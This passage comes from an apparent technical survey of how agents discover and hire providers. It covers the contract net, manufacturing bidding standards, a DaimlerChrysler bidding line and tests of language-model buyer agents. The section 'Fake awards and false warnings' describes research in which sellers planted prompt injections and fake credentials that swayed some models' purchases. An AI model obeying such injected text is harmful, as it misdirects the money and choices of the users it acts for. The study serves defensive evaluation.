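Designers are now returning to the question of whom to ask. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, points out that the contract net leaves open how an initiator discovers providers, and proposes to build the answer into agents' names. Each name has three parts: the organisation that vouches for the agent, a path that describes what it does, such as freight/road/parcel, and a unique identifier. The agent's network address is not part of the name, so the agent can move to another server and keep it. (Rodriguez says that a FIPA agent's identity changes with its address, but under FIPA's 2001 specification the name is permanent and only the addresses can change.)

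The entries go into a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many machines. A fixed formula turns the organisation and the path into a key that determines which machines hold the entry, so any agent can work out where to look without a central server. The formula sends similar paths to unrelated machines, so each agent registers at every level of its path. A parcel courier appears under freight, freight/road and freight/road/parcel, and a search at any of these levels finds it with one lookup. The machines that hold a broad category like freight may get heavy traffic, and Rodriguez warns that popular categories will need limits or splitting.

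Entries expire, as in FIPA's later format. Each entry also includes a statement, signed by the organisation, that the agent has the capability in its name. The signature stops outsiders from registering as the organisation's couriers, but it doesn't show that a courier is online or does its job well.

Rodriguez tested the scheme in several ways:

- **Naming.** The paths could describe all 369 tools in a collection from five current agent frameworks, and no two tools ended up with the same path. But none of the paths had more than two levels, and flat names without any hierarchy also avoided clashes.
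- **Searching.** In a simulation with 10,000 registered agents and 1,000 searches, every search returned exactly the right entries. Rodriguez notes that this was to be expected, because the correct answers came from the same registered paths.
- **Speed.** Reading a name or calculating a key took less than 7 microseconds. This excludes the network, which would take far longer.

A search for an exact path returned 39 agents on average, and a search that also included everything below that path returned 128. Sending a call for proposals to all 128 could lead to 385 messages for one task, so an initiator would still need to contact only a sample of them.

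The simulation ran in the memory of a single program, with no agents crashing or leaving. Rodriguez expects that in a real network, some searches will return agents that have gone offline but whose entries haven't yet expired.

A more basic limit is that an agent has to choose which organisations to search, because the organisation is part of the key, and the scheme has no way to find them. This leaves unsolved one of the problems Rodriguez sets out to solve, in which an agent needs a quote for shipping hazardous materials but doesn't know which firms offer one. If 1,000 couriers each belong to a different firm, Shop needs 1,000 lookups, as many as the calls it was trying to avoid. Each organisation also chooses its own words for its paths, so a search for freight/road misses a firm that uses transport/van, just as FIPA's directory misses "courier" when Shop searches for "parcel-delivery".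 Rodriguez suggests that industry groups could publish lists of equivalent paths, but nobody has yet standardised a format for them.

*Agent Directory* (Jimenez, 2026) addresses the same problem by adapting a directory for small networked devices so that software agents can register their capabilities and clients can search for them. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The IETF's survey *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) distinguishes several settings, including a company's own network and a group of organisations that agree to share their registrations. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that the survey found more than 15 mechanisms for discovering agents, including four competing proposals based on the internet's domain name system. None of these mechanisms has become a standard way to search by meaning, so an initiator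 still has to guess which words a provider used to describe itself.

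## Choosing machines and suppliers in manufacturing

Manufacturers have less trouble with wording, because they already use catalogues that give each property of a part or machine its own identifier. Part 2 of *Sprache für I4.0-Komponenten* (VDI/VDE 2193, 2020), a guideline from two German engineering associations, combines such catalogues with a contract net. It describes a bidding procedure for networked industrial components. "I4.0" is short for Industry 4.0, the German name for manufacturing in which machines, parts and companies exchange data directly.

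VDI/VDE modelled the procedure on the contract net and considered it necessary where components belong to legally independent organisations. The procedure is meant to set up legally binding chains of work between companies without a central controller.

### Who calls and who bids

A component consists of a physical thing, such as a drill or a workpiece, and its asset administration shell, a standard digital description of that thing. Many shells only supply data on request. A proactive shell also has software that makes decisions, so it can act as an agent. Any component with a proactive shell can be an initiator or a provider, so a half-finished part can call for proposals, as a factory can.

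The fullest free account of the procedure is Universität Magdeburg's *Specification Testbed "AAS networked"* (2019), which describes a public test system. Its example is a drilling service. The call gives the diameter, depth, place and delivery time, and a proposal adds a price. Each property has an identifier from ECLASS, a shared catalogue. Drilling depth, for instance, is 0173-1#02-AAJ214#003. The discussion paper behind the guideline, Plattform Industrie 4.0's *I4.0-Sprache* (2018), explains that identifiers are needed because the same property has different names across manufacturers and languages.

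The messages correspond closely to FIPA's:

| German name | English name | FIPA message |
|---|---|---|
| Ausschreibung | callForProposal | cfp |
| Angebot | proposal | propose |
| Absage | refuse | refuse |
| Nicht verstanden | notUnderstood | not-understood |
| Angebotsannahme | acceptProposal | accept-proposal |
| Angebotsablehnung | rejectProposal | reject-proposal |
| Informieren: Bestätigung | informConfirm | inform-done or inform-result |
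| Fehler | failure | failure |
| Aufheben | cancel (a separate procedure) | cancel |

VDI/VDE also included an iterative version and added a chapter on contract law and a section called "Right to silence", neither of which is in FIPA's standard. A provider in the Magdeburg system may ignore a call that FIPA would require it to answer. Every message must identify its conversation and protocol and give the sender's role, whereas FIPA made only the message type compulsory. Messages omit FIPA's fields for the content language and vocabulary because each property has its own identifier.

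Researchers in Magdeburg also worked out the states each side passes through. The initiator sends its call, waits for proposals, evaluates them and then waits for the service. The provider waits for a call, decides whether to take part, checks whether it knows the service, checks the technical requirements, calculates a price, waits for an answer and does the work.

The provider waits one minute for an answer to its offer and then goes back to listening for calls. FIPA did not fix how long an offer lasts. The initiator has no time limit in its last state, which it leaves only when the provider reports that the service is ready. The guideline includes a failure message, but Magdeburg's state table has no step for receiving one, so if a drill breaks down, the initiator waits indefinitely.

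### One bracket and six machines

In this invented example, a steel bracket needs a hole 8 mm wide and 30 mm deep, accurate to 0.05 mm, and has to reach a plant in Stuttgart by noon on Thursday. The bracket's agent broadcasts a call for proposals, and six machines with different owners receive it. Each machine runs its checks in Magdeburg's order.

| Machine | Result of its checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
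| Drill A | Fully booked until Friday | None |
| Paint robot B | Does not know the service | notUnderstood |
| Laser C | Cuts steel only up to 15 mm thick | refuse |
| Drill D | Accurate only to 0.2 mm | refuse |
| Drill E | Can do it for €14 by Thursday, 10:00 | proposal |
| Mill F | Can do it for €19 by Wednesday, 16:00 | proposal |

The call for proposals describes the hole but does not specify the type of machine. Plattform Industrie 4.0 used the same case and pointed out that a drill, a laser cutter or a milling machine might make the hole.

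Drill E wins if the bracket's agent looks for the lowest price, and mill F wins if it looks for the earliest finish. Magdeburg's initiator considers both price and time. *Analyse von Entscheidungsprozessen beim VDI/VDE 2193 Bieterverfahren* (Grunau and Wisniewski, 2021) describes a product that looks for storage space in a warehouse using only one criterion, which may be time, price or effort. The criterion is set in advance, for example when the customer buys the product. The warehouse bases its price on how full it is.

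Magdeburg's first test system would have returned an error message in response to the call for proposals for the bracket, because it accepted only calls with exactly four properties. This call has extra properties for material and accuracy.

The two implementations also use the confirmation message differently. In Magdeburg's, informConfirm means the provider has done the work. Grunau and Wisniewski's warehouse sends its confirmation when it has reserved the space, and the product then marks the storage step as finished. A Magdeburg product dealing with Grunau and Wisniewski's warehouse could therefore record itself as stored while it was still on the factory floor, even though both sides used the right message.

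Some orders need several operations. In an example from VWS4LS, a German project on wiring harnesses, a half-finished product needs seven, from cutting to taping. One machine offers all seven, and three others cover them between them, offering five, one and one. The initiator can give the whole order to the first machine or split it among the other three. To find the cheaper option, it compares the first machine's price with the total for the other three. It should not accept an offer for one part of the split until it has acceptable offers for the rest.

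### Six minutes of bidding

Published tests of the guideline are demonstrations. Magdeburg's first version was not connected to any machines. *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications* (Dietrich, Lechler and Verl, 2026) found that earlier tests had used only a few components. The researchers ran the procedure with 1 to 256 providers and twice as many initiators, all running as software on one computer.

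Each initiator wanted one of five services, and each provider offered one to three of them. A job took 20 seconds on average, and both sides used a response time of five seconds. Initiators chose the cheapest suitable offer and repeated the call for proposals if they got none. There were ten runs for each market size.

With one provider and two initiators, a run took 21.7 seconds on average, but almost no request succeeded because the provider seldom suited the job. With eight providers, nearly every request succeeded after about one call for proposals. With 128 providers, an initiator needed four calls on average. The longest runs took 360 seconds, although two 20-second jobs per provider, with five seconds of bidding for each, would take about 50. Part of the extra time went to starting the initiators, which took as long as 90 seconds for up to 512 of them. The average price fell from over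 9.5 to about 8 as the market grew.

Cautious freight carriers face a similar delay. Offers are binding under the guideline, so a provider that has made one can't make another until it gets a reply or the response time runs out. The providers also answered calls in the order they arrived. If every free drill receives the same call first, all of them offer to make the same hole, one wins, and the rest lose five seconds. In the extreme case, each of the five services would get only one award every five seconds, no matter how many machines provided it, and 512 requests would take about eight and a half minutes.

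Providers can avoid some of this by collecting calls for a few seconds before choosing which to answer. Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues tested that idea in Stuttgart on orders for small multi-tools (*Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS*, 2026). Four agents represented a warehouse, a manufacturer, an engraver and an assembly company. A product called for offers on each step once the steps required before it were complete, and chose among the offers by weighted cost.

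There were five orders, two of which the companies could not fulfil. When providers answered calls in order of arrival, the set took 547.8 seconds. When they collected calls and chose those whose quality requirements best matched their own service, it took 487.7 seconds, or 11% less. Adding an agent to relay messages between the products and the companies gave a time of 548.0 seconds, almost the same as the first. Such an agent is useful for connecting separate networks. The test was far too small to show whether either change would remove the delays in a market of hundreds of agents. It also used timers in place of the machines' work, so it did not cover broken tools or jobs that overran.

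### A production line that ran on bids

The strongest evidence from a working factory predates these tests by two decades. A consortium led by the carmaker DaimlerChrysler built Production 2000+, a production line in which software agents for the workpieces requested bids from agents for the machines. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) explains the method.

At least two machines could perform each operation, and conveyors could carry a workpiece to a machine, past it or back up the line. Whenever a workpiece entered the system or left a machine, its agent called for bids on the operations it needed next. A machine that had room and could do the first of these replied with the number of workpieces it was already responsible for and which of the next operations it could do in a row. The agent chose the machine with the fewest workpieces and broke ties in favor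 of the one that offered the most operations.

A machine remained responsible for a finished workpiece until that workpiece found its next machine. If the machines further along were full, finished workpieces built up until the machine reached its limit and stopped bidding. The machines before it then filled up, back to the loader, which stopped feeding in new workpieces. This slowed the line before the conveyors could jam.

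The procedure differed from the contract net in several ways. Bids had no price or finishing time, and a machine that couldn't do the work did not reply. A machine could bid while it was broken down, because it might be running again by the time the workpiece arrived.

The largest departure from the protocol is that a workpiece could force a full machine to take it. Suppose two machines are full, and each holds a finished workpiece that only the other can process next. Neither can release its workpiece, so both are stuck. Bussmann and Schild had full machines bid with a warning attached. A workpiece normally ignored such a bid. But if every bid carried a warning and none came from a machine further along the line, the workpiece could make an "enforcement award" to a machine further back, which had to accept. They proved that this rule prevents deadlocks. The rule would be hard to impose on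 a supplier with a different owner.

In a typical simulation of 36 machines over 63 hours, the line processed 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. Existing lines reached at most 75%. Some of that difference probably came from the flexible conveyors and interchangeable machines, which would have helped under other control methods too.

DaimlerChrysler then installed the system next to an existing line for cylinder heads at its plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. In tests there, throughput was nearly as high as the simulation had predicted. The company later moved the installation, added two machines and used it to make cylinder heads for five years, until that product reached the end of its life.

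DaimlerChrysler never built a second Production 2000+ system. The system's main advantage was that it could adapt to almost any product, but the company had to pay for that flexibility at the start and might never need it. The bidding worked, but a line rarely made more than two or three major variants at once, so the factory seldom had enough different choices to justify the cost. Simpler loading systems gave similar productivity for less money, and nearly all the lines DaimlerChrysler installed afterwards used them.

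### What is easier in a factory

Production 2000+ had one owner, and a single authority designed all its agents, as in Smith's network. Bussmann and Schild therefore had little reason to expect false bids and chose a simple auction.

That assurance disappears when VDI/VDE 2193 connects separate companies, but each company can still know whom it is dealing with. Magdeburg's provider can check whether a sender is allowed before it looks at the call for proposals. If drill E's owner takes the job and does nothing, the bracket's owner knows which firm to complain to, and that firm can't easily return under a new name.

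The owners can also rely on contract law for payment, penalties and disputes, which neither Magdeburg's messages nor FIPA's cover. A binding offer and its acceptance can support a legal claim. This protection is worth more on a large order of castings than on a €14 hole, where a claim would cost more than the loss. The software covers little of what a real contract contains. In the multi-tool test, Dietrich and colleagues represented different contract terms and costs only roughly.

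A shared vocabulary helps only if everyone uses it the same way. In Magdeburg's printed messages, the call asks for a "drillingDiameter" of 30, while the confirmation reports a "diameter" of 50 under a different identifier. The multi-tool software compared requests with services by looking for properties with identical short names, so it would not have matched these two. A newcomer to such a market has to use the same names and identifiers as the other participants, and interpret messages such as the confirmation as they do, before it can make a valid bid.

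## Language-model agents choosing providers in a simulated market

A language-model agent can read an offer in almost any wording, so it depends less on shared identifiers than a factory's machines do, but it may still choose badly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in a simulated market at Microsoft Research, where language models acted for both the customers and the businesses.

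### A hundred customers and 300 businesses

The customers wanted either a meal from a Mexican restaurant or work from a contractor. One typical request was for crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent did not know in advance which businesses could meet the request or what they charged.

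The customer's agent searched for businesses and wrote to some of them. A business could reply with an order proposal that listed items, quantities and prices, and the customer accepted by paying. Bansal and colleagues measured each purchase by its utility to the customer:

```
utility = V × F − P
```

P is the price paid, and V is what the order is worth to the customer. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items, and added up all the customers' utilities to get consumer welfare. If an order costs $20 on average, a customer who requires outdoor seating gains $20 by paying that price at a suitable restaurant, and loses $20 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

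The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Several models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search returned the three best-matching businesses, but they did worse with a more realistic keyword search. Even then, the commercial models beat a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements.

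### More search results, worse purchases

In the chemical-emergency simulation, an initiator that compared more bids got a better winner. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite when they raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the study, gives these approximate welfare totals, out of a possible 2,200:

| Model | 3 results | 100 results | Fall |
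|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 67% |

Bansal and colleagues report a larger fall for GPT-5, 44%, and note that they ran it with minimal reasoning.

Most models wrote to only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini wrote to all of them, but its customers did worse than with three results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses add to the text a model has to keep track of and make the earliest proposals more likely to be poor.

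Unsuitable purchases greatly reduce welfare under this measure. In the $20 example, if a share q of customers buy from unsuitable restaurants and everyone pays the average price, the average utility is 20 − 40q. Therefore, 22 unsuitable purchases out of 100 would cut welfare by 44%. The earlier formula for the best of k bids omits this loss because it assumes that the initiator judges every bid correctly.

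### The first proposal usually won

The customers' agents also tended to pay whichever business sent the first proposal. Microsoft gives these shares:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The least extreme result came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe the pattern as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality.

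Their results support the claim about speed but not the comparison with quality, because no reported test included a later proposal that was better. In their related test of list order, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, a customer lost nothing by taking the first. The percentages are also all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. Still, most agents stopped looking as soon as they had an acceptable offer, even though they had instructions to find the lowest price.

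The cost of accepting the first proposal depends on how much prices vary. If three suitable restaurants each have a price equally likely to fall anywhere between $15 and $25, the first proposal averages $20 and the cheapest averages $17.50, so a customer saves an average of $2.50 by waiting for all three. A customer that pays $20 at an unsuitable restaurant is $40 worse off than one that pays $20 at a suitable one, so one such mistake cancels the average savings from 16 price comparisons.

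### What a deadline would change

The market's steps resemble FIPA's, with some missing:

| FIPA's contract net | Magentic Marketplace |
|---|---|
| cfp, with a deadline | Text message, with no set deadline |
| propose | Order proposal |
| refuse | Text message, if the business answers |
| accept-proposal | Payment that quotes the proposal's identifier |
| reject-proposal | None |
| inform-done, inform-result or failure | None |

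The customer awards the contract by paying for the service before receiving it. The simulation ends at payment, so no business can take the money and fail to deliver.

FIPA's protocol places evaluation after the deadline. To follow this order, the customer's software would have to hold the proposals until then and show them to the model together, as JADE's `handleAllResponses` does. Instructing the model to wait would be less reliable, since it could still pay before the deadline.

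Most models can compare offers they see side by side. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel bookings to make, with two or three hotels in each, and repeated every task with the options swapped. Five small open models took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. The test differed from the Microsoft market in having no sellers, messages or delays, but it suggests that a deadline would remove much of the advantage of answering first.

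The order of the list could still matter when offers are close. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how models choose among software tools, listing one of two identical tools first raised its share by about 72 percentage points with one model, while Claude favoured the one listed second. The customer's software can deal with this by shuffling the proposals.

A deadline also doesn't determine how the model weighs the offers. One of Kireyev's tasks had a room at $148 with a guest rating of 8.0 and another at $281 with a rating of 8.2. GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper room and Phi-4 Mini the more expensive one. Across all the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393. Shop's owner can see and change its rule of £3 per hour, but an owner who leaves the choice to a language model gets that model's rule. GPT-5.4 valued an extra point of guest rating at $107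 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano at $500, so switching to a smaller version could change the rule.

Contacting more parties does not guarantee a better choice. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reverses the roles, with a seller's agent choosing among buyers. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning talked to 3.8 buyers on average but made its deal with the best one only 46.5% of the time. In a variant where the highest opening offer usually came from the buyer with the largest budget, GPT-5.1 without reasoning talked to 1.1 buyers on average and found the best one 69.1% of the time. A call for proposals collects only opening offers, so how well they indicate the best choice matters as much as their number.

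### Fake awards and false warnings

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, in five versions:

- **Authority:** invented awards and certificates, such as a listing in the Michelin guide.
- **Social proof:** fake reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- **Loss aversion:** warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- **Basic prompt injection:** text that imitates a system instruction to always choose this business.
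- **Strong prompt injection:** a fake emergency notice that rivals have been closed or are under investigation by the FBI.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but under strong prompt injection the honest restaurants' average fell to 1.6 payments out of a possible 3. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection, and the two open models were also swayed by fake awards and reviews. Bansal and colleagues class GPT-4.1 as resistant, but a caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

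Later tests suggest that newer models are still open to persuasion, especially when it looks like evidence. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compares a fictional brand with a well-known one that has the same specifications. Claims of authority or popularity overcame the known brand's lead 50% to 73% of the time, while three kinds of sales pressure did so only 9.6% to 12.9% of the time. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%. In *Advertising to Agents*, plain praise also raised a tool's share by about 43 percentage points, and a warning in the system prompt helped only one model out of five.

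A deadline gives no protection here, because the misleading text arrives with the honest offers. The text could also affect how the model reads the other proposals, for example through a false warning about rivals. *Advertising to Agents* recommends giving the model structured fields for capabilities and limits, and withholding the providers' sales text when it chooses. That would stop a restaurant from inserting an instruction, but the restaurant could still enter "yes" under outdoor seating when it has none.

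### A2A has tasks but no bids

Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents with different owners hand tasks to each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that over 150 organisations have adopted it. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its network address and how other agents can log in. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which make it harder to impersonate an agent but don't prove that the agent has the skills it lists.

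In A2A, a task begins as submitted, moves to working, and may pause while the provider waits for more input. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The provider returns its result as an artifact, which can contain text, files or data.

These states roughly cover what happens in a contract net after the award. A2A has no call for proposals, bid or award of its own. It does support a kind of negotiation, but *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is about the form of the exchange, such as text, audio or video.

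Shop could still run a contract net over A2A by treating each quotation as a task. It would send ten couriers a task to quote for crate 17. Seven would complete it and return an artifact with a price and a time, and three would reject it. Shop would then send C2 a second task, to deliver the crate. Each step is valid A2A, but the protocol doesn't connect the £58 in C2's artifact to the second task, so the owners would have to agree separately that a quotation is binding. Shop would also have to set its own deadline, and the six losing couriers would hear nothing unless Shop messaged them.

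### Why offers in prose are hard to compare

Bhatt and colleagues point out that the contract net is awkward for language-model agents because their skills are often qualitative and their results vary. Both make it harder to score a proposal.

Suppose Shop's owner wants a report on rival couriers. One agent offers "a thorough competitor analysis, today" for $3. Another offers profiles of the ten largest rivals, with sources, for $4. These may not be the same job, since a thorough analysis could cover ten rivals or three. Shop's model has to estimate what the first offer includes, and that estimate may matter much more than the $1 difference in price. Asking for the number of rivals and the number of sources in separate fields would help, although no field can fully capture the quality of the analysis.

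The chance of success is harder still to read from an offer. The same model can do a task well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, so one good sample proves little. Suppose a good report is worth $30, and one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. The difference is worth $3 per report on average. A $3 difference in price is visible at once. To detect the difference in reliability, Shop would need about 100 results from each agent, because with n results each, the standard error of the difference is

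```
√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n) = 0.5 / √n
```

This equals 0.05, half the difference, when n is 100. Either agent's owner may well have changed the underlying model by then, which would make the earlier results a poor guide.

### What COALESCE saved

COALESCE is a method by which an agent decides whether to do a task itself or pay another agent. Its full cost of outsourcing includes the price, the transfer of data, checking and integrating the result, delay and risk. The risk term is

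```
risk = value × (1 − (1 − f)(1 − s)(1 − q))
```

where f, s and q are the chances of failure, a security breach and poor quality. For the $30 report, chances of 5%, 2% and 10% add $4.86 to the cost, more than either agent's price.

The customer rules out agents whose skills don't match, ranks the rest by cost, reliability, delay and security, and hires the best one if it scores high enough. In 10% of cases it instead hires an agent at random, to learn about agents it would otherwise never try. The customer chooses before opening a task over A2A, so there is no round of bidding.

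Bhatt and colleagues report results from a simulation and from two tests with real models:

| | Simulation | Real models, no random hiring | Real models, random hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 239 runs | 35 tasks | 240 tasks |
| Reported cost reduction | 41.8% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Tasks outsourced | 33.0% | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Confirmed calls to outside models | None | 2 | 28 |

The 41.8% saving comes from simulated agents that used no language models and whose costs, prices and performance followed mathematical distributions. The simulated providers were perfectly reliable and described their abilities honestly. Savings were largest in small markets, at 70.9% with 5 customers and 10 providers, and fell to 35.4% with 50 customers and 100 providers.

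The 20.3% saving, which appears to be measured, doesn't fit the prices in the test. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while the three outside providers charged $0.80, $1.50 and $2.00. All 240 tasks would have cost less than half a cent locally, while sending 28 of them to the cheapest provider would have cost $22.40. Bhatt and colleagues also mention a saving of 344.4% on a single task, which is impossible unless the provider pays the customer.

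The random hires accounted for 11.4% of tasks, the same share as all outsourcing, so the ranking method seems never to have led to a hire. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the price gap made local work the rational choice, and they call the dependence on random hiring a design flaw. They still credit random hiring with raising savings from 1.9% to 20.3%, although the two tests also differed in the number and types of tasks. COALESCE therefore offers a useful list of costs to consider, but no sound evidence that outsourcing saved agents money.

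### An auction in three messages

Albayaydh and Zhao proposed a way to add bidding to A2A without changing the protocol. They defined three messages for a sealed-bid auction, which agents can send inside ordinary A2A tasks:

| Message | Main contents |
|---|---|
| bid | The bidder's identity, its bid and a commitment code |
| reveal | The same bid and the secret number behind the code |
| allocation_result | The winner, the price and each bidder's payment |

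The bidder calculates the code from its bid and a secret number. After bidding closes, the bidder reveals both, and the auctioneer recalculates the code to check that the bid hasn't changed. However, the first message already contains the bid, so the bidder has to trust the auctioneer not to pass it on. Sending only the code at first would avoid this.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid those amounts, the third wins and pays 65. It has no reason to bid anything other than 90, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A selfish provider in an ordinary contract net, like a selfish freight centre in TRACONET, would bid above its cost. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes the same problem among agents that bid to answer a user's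 request. They bid less than the job is worth to them, and the agent that values it most can lose. Shop could reverse the second-price rule by hiring the cheapest courier at the second-cheapest courier's price. This works well when bids consist only of a price, but Shop also cares about time.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran the auction 30 times with each of two Llama models. The bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Its errors did not change the outcome because any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. If the second bidder had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost. The auction was therefore an easy test of whether the right bidder wins, and 30 repeats with the same values are weak evidence about other cases.

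Pairs of agents also divided two goods that each valued differently. Giving each agent the good it preferred would have produced the maximum joint value of 400, and splitting both goods evenly 300, or 75% of the maximum. Without a set format, agreements averaged about 75% to 76% of the maximum. With fixed message types and a program that checked each message against the rules, the average rose to 78% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger one, though the checking program added nothing to the larger model's average. Every negotiation in a set format ended in agreement.

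Each of these trials used one small model for both sides. The published sample code passes messages directly between the two sides, without an A2A connection, so the study is better evidence about the models and message formats than about how A2A works in practice.

A third experiment came closest to allocating work. Three agents had to agree on who would do each of five tasks, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to their set-up and partly to the difficulty of getting three agents to accept an identical plan within six rounds. A contract net doesn't need such agreement, because one initiator awards each task.
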